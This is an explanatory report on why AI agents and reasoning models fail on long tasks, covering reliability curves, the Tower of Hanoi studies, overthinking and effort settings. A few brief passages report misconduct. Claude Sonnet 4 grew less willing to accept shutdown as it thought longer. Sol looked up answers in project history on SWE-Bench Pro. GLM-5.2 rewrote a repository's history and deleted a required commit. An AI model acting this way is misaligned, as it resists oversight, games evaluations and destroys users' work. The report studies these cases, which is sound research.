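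If Ord is right, an agent's reliability at every task length follows from its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a long half-life may still be dependable only on very short tasks. With a half-life of four hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on 77-minute tasks, 90% on tasks of about 36 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of three and a half minutes.

The two curves are hard to tell apart on short tasks but differ on long ones. Here METR's curve has β = 1, chosen for illustration:

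| Task length | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of h | 84% | 80% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 25% | 33% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% |
| 8h | 0.4% | 11% |

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried both curves on a different set of problems, taken from Project Euler, a website of hard mathematical problems that usually require programming. They used 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 recent problems and took the typical time of the five fastest people as the length of each problem. After they grouped problems of similar length, a constant hazard explained a median of 92% of the variation in success, measured on a logarithmic scale, across the 22 model versions with the most data. They call this moderate support because grouping smooths out much of the noise.

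With METR's curve, the strongest models available in April 2026 had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the record horizon had been doubling about every 75 days. These horizons apply only to Project Euler and cannot be compared directly with METR's, because the tasks differ and the fastest solvers on the site are much quicker than a typical expert.

Even a perfect fit would not show that agents fail because small errors add up. Holmes and Schmitt point out that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one good mathematical idea. A model may be less likely to find that idea in problems that take people longer, which would produce a similar curve without a long chain of steps.

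Whether the risk of error is constant also depends on the unit used to measure it. For one version of GPT-5.4, the number of tokens used per correct answer grew as human time to the power 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long took the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. A risk that is constant per human minute would therefore rise per token as the model writes more, so the risk can't be constant in both units.

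A further objection is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally risky, it would have completed only 2% on all eight, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. In such a mix, average success falls quickly at first, as the model fails the hard tasks, and then levels off. The overall decline is therefore slower than exponential, even if each kind of task has a constant hazard.

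### Do agents fail faster than the formula predicts?

Khanal and colleagues claim instead that success falls faster than pⁿ as tasks get longer. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need.

They single out two models to support the claim, treating a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed only 22%. Mistral Nemo should have completed 29% of the medium tasks but completed 12%.

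The results for all ten models do not bear this out. The last column below applies the same calculation to each model separately and then takes the average. It extends the pattern by treating very long tasks as eight times as long as short ones:

| Tasks | Human time | Average success | Predicted by pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | – |
| Medium | 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 62.1% |
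| Long | 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 45.6% |
| Very long | Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 29.0% |

Success on medium tasks is slightly below the prediction. On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, as did all ten on very long tasks. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but average success on very long tasks is far above the prediction and slightly higher than on long tasks. The multipliers also favor the claim. A task of 30 to 120 minutes is at least six times as long as a five-minute one, and a larger multiplier would lower the predictions further.

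The long tasks that Khanal and colleagues tested were probably harder from the start. In their results for one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before it had completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. An agent that fails at the first part has not yet had a long chain in which to accumulate errors. Khanal and colleagues instead attribute the supposed faster decline to an agent's tendency to persist in an error once it makes one, which can lower success when the agent would otherwise have recovered.

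The kind of work mattered more than its length. Averaged over the ten models, the score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on short programming tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, such as reading or writing a file, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A time horizon measured on one kind of work can therefore be a poor guide to performance on another.

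## Why did reasoning models fail on longer versions of simple puzzles?

The reasoning models of early 2025 could explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but could not reliably write out the hundreds of moves that its larger versions need. Researchers at Apple presented this and similar failures as signs of a basic limit on reasoning. Critics found faults in the tests, and some of the reported failures don't count because the puzzles had no solution. The finding that models fail to carry out a long, familiar procedure has held up better.

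### An easy split and a long execution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) uses it to introduce recursion, which means solving a problem by way of smaller copies of itself. To move D disks:

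1. Move the top D − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the D − 1 disks from the middle peg onto it.

Moving the smaller stack is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same split works again, until only single disks are left. With three disks, this takes three moves, then one, then three more. If M(D) is the number of moves for D disks, then M(D) = 2M(D − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, which gives

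M(D) = 2ᴰ − 1.

No shorter solution exists. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but makes the plan no harder.

A solver can even find a move in the Tower of Hanoi without searching or working through the recursion. A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a method that uses the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. Move 6 is 110, and its last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction, so its destination is fixed too.

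### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025, revised November 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues chose puzzles because puzzles can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves for size N | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7–9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
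| River Crossing | Get N actors and their N agents across in a small boat | Grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Grows roughly in line with N | By 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator played through every answer. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

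On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on large ones.

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but fewer near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were far below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues also put pseudocode for the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that current models may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

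### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the longer answers ran into output limits. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen described it as a joke filled with errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But its arguments don't depend on how it was written, and some are easy to check.

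At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi has the following length:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The answer to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle could not fit into 64,000 tokens, so failing at that size is not evidence about a model's reasoning. Apple's revised version leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an 8-disk answer fits easily, and Lawsen concedes in a second version that the collapse came well before the token limit.

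Lawsen suggested that the models stop early because they treat the answer as too long. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, saw something similar when he repeated the Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. Chan regards this as good judgment and says it would be a natural result of training on maths and programming problems, where carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps is rarely a good idea.

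This is a convincing explanation for the drop in thinking tokens on large Hanoi puzzles. It is less convincing for the other puzzles, where the answers are short but Shojaee and colleagues mostly saw the same drop. It also doesn't explain the failures on puzzles with seven and eight disks, which are smaller than the size at which Chan saw Claude skip the work.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested more directly whether models failed because the answers were too long. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new prompt from the resulting position. They ran this ten times at each size from three to ten disks. Each answer was short, yet the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking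 turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, and mostly went back and forth through legal moves without getting closer to a solution.

So the length of the answer was not the only obstacle. Errors could still have accumulated, though, because splitting the list into stages leaves the same number of moves to get right. The stages also don't match the puzzle's structure. A model that starts mid-game has to work out which of the smaller towers it was moving, so these short stages may be harder than they look.

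### River crossings with no solution

In River Crossing, an actor can't be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. According to the paper, the boat held two people for puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people for puzzles with more pairs. The models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs, which Lawsen and Chan both pointed out are impossible to solve with a three-person boat.

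The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say they made the change because larger puzzles need a four-seat boat, which alters their structure. They stand by the result for three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. Four seats allow a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. This routine fails with three seats because only one whole pair fits, and that pair would have to row back. The model had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

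The number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves but only requires following a routine. It failed on the three-pair river crossing, which takes 11 moves but requires a search.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest a different reason, that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web. Chan replies that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, even on Wikipedia, under older names such as "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". He also noticed that models did much better on three pairs when the prompt used one of those names, which he acknowledges counts somewhat against his own side. The names don't change the rules, so the improvement suggests that the models were partly remembering a solution.

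### Small errors or a different approach?

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi seems to collapse suddenly partly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves required. Suppose a model solves 90% of seven-disk puzzles and makes errors at a constant rate per move. It would then solve 81% with eight disks, 43% with ten and 3% with twelve, even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

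R1's results are compatible with such a decline. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. The constant-rate formula predicts about 3% for nine disks, and at that rate R1 could easily fail all 25 attempts.

Shojaee and colleagues reject one version of this explanation, that the errors come from randomness in how a model picks its tokens. When they ran R1 without that randomness, it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. This is good evidence that randomness isn't the main cause. But a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one, so errors could still add up.

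The positions of the errors are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. On ten-disk puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first wrong move at around move 100. At the corresponding error rate of about 1% per move, about a quarter of its five-disk solutions should have failed, but almost none did. Models also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, despite getting past move 100 with ten. Something about the larger puzzle seems to have made even the early moves less reliable. One plausible cause is the behavior Chan saw, in which the model no longer works out the moves before writing them down.

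### What does a list of moves measure?

Lawsen proposed asking for a program instead. He asked several models for a Lua function that prints the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, and they were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, but the result is not in much doubt. Chan argues that a model understands the puzzle if it can explain the solution and write the program. He says he would write a script himself rather than attempt 1,023 moves by hand.

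Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. The objection is fair for the Hanoi test in particular, since the program is a textbook exercise. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points out that a model may also recall the usual sequence of moves when it writes the whole solution at once. So although a correct program is evidence that the model knows how to split the puzzle, and a correct list of moves is evidence that it can carry out the split, either could come from memory. A new puzzle would be a better test of whether a model can find a split for itself.

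The experiment with the supplied algorithm fits this reading. Chan argues that the models already knew the algorithm, so the pseudocode told them nothing new. In response, Apple's revised version repeats the experiment on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where supplying an algorithm did not help either. But that algorithm tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so following it by hand could take far more than the 24 moves of a four-checker solution. This makes the result weaker evidence than the one from the Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode produces the solution without any searching.

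*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a failure of execution. A small Qwen3 model without a long chain of thought correctly listed the first 22 moves of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. At move 23, it moved the fifth-smallest disk instead of the smallest. After about 40 more moves, it reported at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

A list of moves alone doesn't show whether a reasoning model chose the wrong move or had lost track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) makes these errors easier to tell apart by giving the model the best strategy and having it write down the position after every move. The model has misapplied the strategy if it makes a wrong move from a correctly recorded position, and it has lost track of the disks if it records the wrong position after a correct move.

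Apple's tests and these replications used models from 2025, so they don't establish where a late-2026 model would fail without code. Newer models can probably handle longer puzzles, since GPT-5 could keep a running sum for much longer than R1 could. With code, the 2025 models could already solve the Tower of Hanoi, because they could write the program and a computer would run it without error. Even without code, a system that gave each move to a separate model call and took votes on the answers solved the 20-disk puzzle in late 2025, which takes more than a million moves.

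## How does long deliberation go wrong?

A reasoning model can keep checking an answer that is already right, drop a good idea before working it out, or reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one. When it thinks for longer, its mistakes also tend to vary more from one attempt to the next. Researchers described all these failures in models from 2024 and 2025. Models from the second half of 2026 still waste much of their thinking, but on standard maths and science questions, more effort usually raises accuracy or leaves it about the same.

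### Solving the same problem 13 times

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, used 39 tokens to work out that 2 plus 3 is 5. It then solved the problem 12 more times, using 901 tokens in all. It counted objects, subtracted to check the sum, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. Several of the later solutions repeated earlier ones.

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this overthinking. They divided the responses of QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 on three sets of maths problems into separate solutions. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time, yet the models usually wrote two to four solutions per response. They wrote more for easier problems. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.9 at the two hardest.

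Chen and colleagues measure the waste by dividing the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total number in the response. For 2 + 3, this gives 39/901, or 4.3%. R1 averaged between 46% and 51% on the three sets, so about half its tokens came after the first correct answer.

The measure relies on hindsight, because it uses the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it responds. Some checking is worthwhile, and in up to 8% of these cases the right answer appeared only in a later solution. But the need to catch errors doesn't explain why the models checked easy problems more than hard ones. A likelier cause is that training like R1's rewarded right answers without penalizing length, so an extra check didn't reduce the reward. The extra checking is also easy to reduce. After further training on shortened versions of its own responses, QwQ used 48.6% fewer tokens on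 MATH500 with no loss of accuracy.

### Dropping a good idea too early

On hard problems, the same models often gave up on an approach too soon. In one example, QwQ had to find points that satisfy two equations. Within 411 tokens it recognized that both equations describe ellipses, which was a good start. It then moved through 24 other lines of thought, used about 7,270 more tokens and ended with a guess.

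Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, use the term "underthinking" for abandoning promising ideas too early. In the models they studied, wrong answers were on average 225% longer than right ones and switched approach far more often. They had two other models judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to the known answer, and the judges accepted at least one idea in more than 70% of the wrong responses.

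That figure is probably too high, because the judges accepted 18% of the wrong ideas in a test. At that rate, if their errors are independent, a response with ten wrong ideas and no right ones would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept.

An experiment that discouraged switching gives better evidence. A model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score and converting the scores into probabilities. For the first 600 tokens of each new idea, Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the score of words such as "alternatively". This divides the odds of writing the word by about 20, so an even chance of switching falls to about 5%. The models needed no retraining. These are the results on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

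| Model | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

The penalty helped the weakest model most. With the penalty, R1 switched less than half as often, but its accuracy rose by only one point, so frequent switching seems to explain few of its mistakes. Prompting R1 to finish every idea did not help (72.4% accuracy).

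### Why are long chains wrong more often?

It is tempting to conclude from the 225% figure that long chains cause wrong answers. But hard problems lead to both longer chains and more mistakes, so the two would go together even if length did no harm. Suppose a model uses the same number of tokens on a problem whether it gets it right or wrong:

| Problems | Tokens per answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
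| 100 easy | 2,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 hard | 10,000 | 30 | 70 |

In this invented example, the right answers average 4,000 tokens and the wrong ones 9,000, but making the model write less would not improve its results.

One way to remove the effect of question difficulty is to collect many answers to the same question and compare the long ones with the short ones. Even then, a chain may be long because of an early mistake.

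A stricter test changes the length of the chain of thought directly. *s1* (2025) did this with a technique called budget forcing. When the model produced the marker that ends the chain, a program replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model continued. The gains from the extra thinking eventually levelled off.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the technique further, using three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The model and problems stayed the same, so differences in difficulty can't explain the fall.

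They propose that extra thinking mainly makes the answers more varied. In their simplified model, the answer is a number drawn from a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centered on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centers and S is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

exp(−d²/2S) / √(2πS).

The expected reward is largest when S = d², where S is the sum of the variances of the answers and the reward curve, and d is the distance from the average answer to the curve's peak. Similarly, an archer who aims to the left of a target will hit it more often if the arrows scatter somewhat, but less often if they scatter too much. If d is 2 and the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1, the expected reward is 0.07 when the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. It rises to 0.12 at 1.7 and falls to 0.09 at 3.9.

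In the one model that Ghosal and colleagues checked, the answers did become more varied with each added "Wait". They conclude that the early gains are an illusion, but their formula assumes that more thinking never brings the model's answers closer to correct on average. Some of the gains could come from corrected mistakes. The later losses may also be partly due to the method, because an inserted "Wait" implies that the model's last answer was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that forcing a small model to continue can do harm, but weaker evidence about a model that stops on its own.

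### Talking itself out of an easy answer

Inverse scaling means accuracy falls as a model thinks longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks designed to provoke it. In the simplest one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always 2.

They varied chain length in two ways. In the natural condition, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. In the controlled condition, they asked for a certain amount of thinking, using either a token budget or the model's own effort setting.

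Each family of models had its own weakness:

- Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect at counting when it did not think at all. With long chains, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractors were mathematical and about 80% when they were code. Its chains often reached the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details.
- OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the distractors but fell for familiar wording. One question says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but o3 tended to treat such questions as the famous puzzles they resembled. It did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognize.
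- R1's accuracy at counting fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest when there were five mathematical distractors. This happened only in the natural condition.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

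Comparing responses of natural length with those where the researchers requested more thinking helps show whether long reasoning causes errors or results from the model struggling. On logic puzzles in which the model matches people to positions and jobs, longer natural responses were less accurate for all the models, and the longest were full of second-guessing and untested possibilities. When the researchers requested more thinking, the pattern was much less consistent, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again. Much of the decline in natural responses on these puzzles may therefore come from chains that were long because the model was already stuck. On the counting task, Claude Opus 4 also became less accurate when asked to think more, which is stronger evidence that the extra thinking itself lowered accuracy.

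Longer thinking can also change what a model says about itself. The share of responses in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it thought for longer. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that inverse scaling exists but can't show how often it happens in normal use.

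### Different mistakes on each attempt

A model may fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

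For example, a model that always picks the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question has an incoherence of 0%. If it picks the right option 90% of the time and one particular wrong option otherwise, its incoherence is 90%, using squared error. A high figure means that the mistakes are inconsistent, so asking again may fix them, and even an accurate model can have a high figure.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer chains. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers took at least 30 answers to each question and split them at the median length. The longer answers were still clearly more incoherent on both the science questions and the programming tasks, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

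Giving the models a larger thinking budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So unusually long chains are associated with erratic answers, but asking for more thinking mostly does not make answers more erratic. This fits the idea that a chain often runs long because the model is having trouble. The result also limits what the experiments with "Wait" can show, since inserting a word into a small model's chain is a cruder change than using a setting the model learned in training.

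### How models learn to think more or less

Many models now let the user choose how much they think. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released that July, came in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. The settings have similar names across companies, but Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe quite different methods behind them:

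- OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a keyword for the effort level in the prompt.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 has a thinking budget, and a program interrupts the chain when the budget runs out.
- Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 in training when it exceeded a token budget for the problem.
- DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties, then trained V4 to imitate them.
- Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a number for the effort level during reinforcement learning and charged it for each token.

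Penalizing a model for the tokens it uses in training addresses the likely cause of overthinking. As an invented example, suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens. A check that takes 5,000 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. If the penalty is a tenth as large, the check only has to add more than half a percentage point. A model trained with penalties of several sizes can learn to stop early at low effort and keep checking at high effort.

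Sun and colleagues measured what the settings buy in eight models from mid-2026. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and the much cheaper Luna, on the 2026 AIME and two sets of tasks for agents:

| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
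| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Luna, SWE-Bench Pro | 40.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% |

Sol gets most of the benefit of reasoning from the lowest setting, while Luna keeps improving up to the highest. Sol's drops at the highest setting are too small to mean much. They amount to three of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and one of the 44 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and each model attempted each task only once per setting. On AIME, seven of the eight models did best, or tied for best, at the highest setting tested. Inkling, however, did worse on Terminal-Bench at maximum effort (37.1%) than with reasoning switched off (42.7%). A time limit on each task may have lowered scores at the slower settings.

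The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from a corrected version of the test. In the original version, an agent could find the real fix in the project's history. Sol looked it up on 16% of the tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting, where it scored 77.3%, compared with 59.1% on the corrected version. A score can therefore rise with effort because the model looks up fixes more often, rather than because it reasons better.

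### Which failures remain in 2026?

Overthinking has persisted, but its harm is now mostly financial. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Across all the models and tests, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that didn't need the extra effort. Switching reasoning off does not always save money. In one comparison, Luna cost more than four times as much without reasoning as at low effort, averaging 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

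Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tested how much of its reasoning an agent can do without. A language model marked passages that only repeated known information or padded the text, and a program deleted them while Kimi K3 was working. This removed 41–46% of the reasoning on two sets of tasks with little effect on the success rate. The marking was not perfect, though, and in a related test with short tool-use tasks, deleting the marked text after the first turn cut the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%.

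A model can also do extra checking and still miss a requirement of the task. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to remove secrets from a code repository without disturbing the rest. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that had to stay.

Underthinking is harder to track, partly because companies such as OpenAI hide their models' chains of thought. It can't be lowering scores much on competition maths, where Sol now solves nearly every problem. Inverse scaling is rare on standard tests, but it was absent from them in 2025 too, so good scores on those tests don't show whether current models can ignore an irrelevant probability in a question about fruit.

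Agents still often give inconsistent results. When Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. In a separate experiment with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals happened about as often as expected by chance. The higher setting may not have made those eight tasks harder, because a second run at the same setting would also have failed some previously solved tasks.

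One response is to start at the lowest effort setting and try again at the highest only if the answer fails an outside check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5% compared with always using maximum effort. The method needs a reliable check, and the comparison favors it because it gets two attempts while the fixed setting gets one.

### Does more thinking help to pick stocks?

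Extra thinking helps less when the model lacks information and cannot check its answer. Some reasoning can still help it recall facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy on short factual questions rose from 20.1% to 41.4% when it could reason, but making models think for longer did not reliably help further. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent relationship between reasoning effort and error when models estimated numerical quantities.

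*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested how reasoning effort affects stock picking. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 American stocks. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten, bet against the bottom ten and held both positions for five days. Chen and Wang tested small models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, each with price data, news, or news with the company names removed. They compared low reasoning effort with none, or with the minimum for Google's model, which has no setting that guarantees zero reasoning.

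None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. Six of the estimates were positive and three negative, but all were very uncertain. For DeepSeek with price data, reasoning added an estimated 0.06 percentage points a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.20. That range includes effects that would matter a great deal to an investor, so the study doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

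In the one clear result, low effort reduced DeepSeek's returns when the news had no company names. Chen and Wang ran the models three times on a subset of 48 days, and returns were worse each time, by an average of 0.09 percentage points a day. Because all three runs used the same days, they rule out a fluke in the model's output but not one in the market. Over the full year, the estimated effect was slightly positive.

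The study also provides little evidence about long deliberation in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Judging by the total token count, Luna used only about 90 reasoning tokens per batch of 25 stocks at low effort. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning settings, and its returns did not rise steadily from one setting to the next.

*Quant-Arena* (2026) had nine models design trading strategies and reports that six did best below their highest effort setting. Each model had about four settings, so if effort made no difference, the highest setting would be best for only about two of the nine. It was best for three, so the result is not good evidence of overthinking.

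## Can a model repair its own mistakes in mid-chain?

A model can often repair a slip that contradicts another part of its chain of thought. Reasoning models recover from most of the errors that researchers insert into their chains. They are worse at catching their own mistakes, and may never correct a misread question or a poor division of the problem into parts.

### How repair changes the arithmetic

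The formula pⁿ gives the chance that a chain never contains an error. If the model can fix errors, what matters is whether the chain is correct at the end. Suppose that at each step, a correct chain goes wrong with probability e and a wrong chain recovers with probability r. The share of correct chains, c, settles where as many chains go wrong as recover, so ce = (1 − c)r. This gives

c = r / (e + r).

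With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, about 95% of chains are correct at any great length. Here are some other cases with the same e:

| Repair rate r | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2, but one error in ten is permanent | 87% | 37% |

The formula's main assumption is that the model can notice and undo every error. In the last row, the model cannot repair one error in ten, so success again falls towards zero as the chain grows. The chain can still run ten times as long as it could without repair before success drops to 37%. The errors that a model never notices therefore matter most over a very long chain.

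The formula also assumes that e and r stay constant. Guo and colleagues use a similar model and acknowledge that it is a simplification, because a transformer reads its whole context and not just the latest state. An old error may be harder to repair once many later steps depend on it. Measuring r by counting errors is also hard, because a model can carry out a step correctly and still pass on a wrong result.

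### What happens when researchers insert errors?

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) directly measured how well nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovered from changes to their chains of thought on maths, science and logic problems. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. They then had the same model continue the chain eight times.

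The table shows how much longer the chains became, not counting the inserted text. Each figure is the median of the nine models.

| Change to the chain | Change in length |
|---|---|
| A correct next step written by another model | +6% |
| The whole chain so far, reworded | −37% |
| Random characters scattered through the last step | +18% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| A wrong next step | +16% |
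| A false mathematical fact | +20% |
| The start of a chain on an unrelated topic | +35% |

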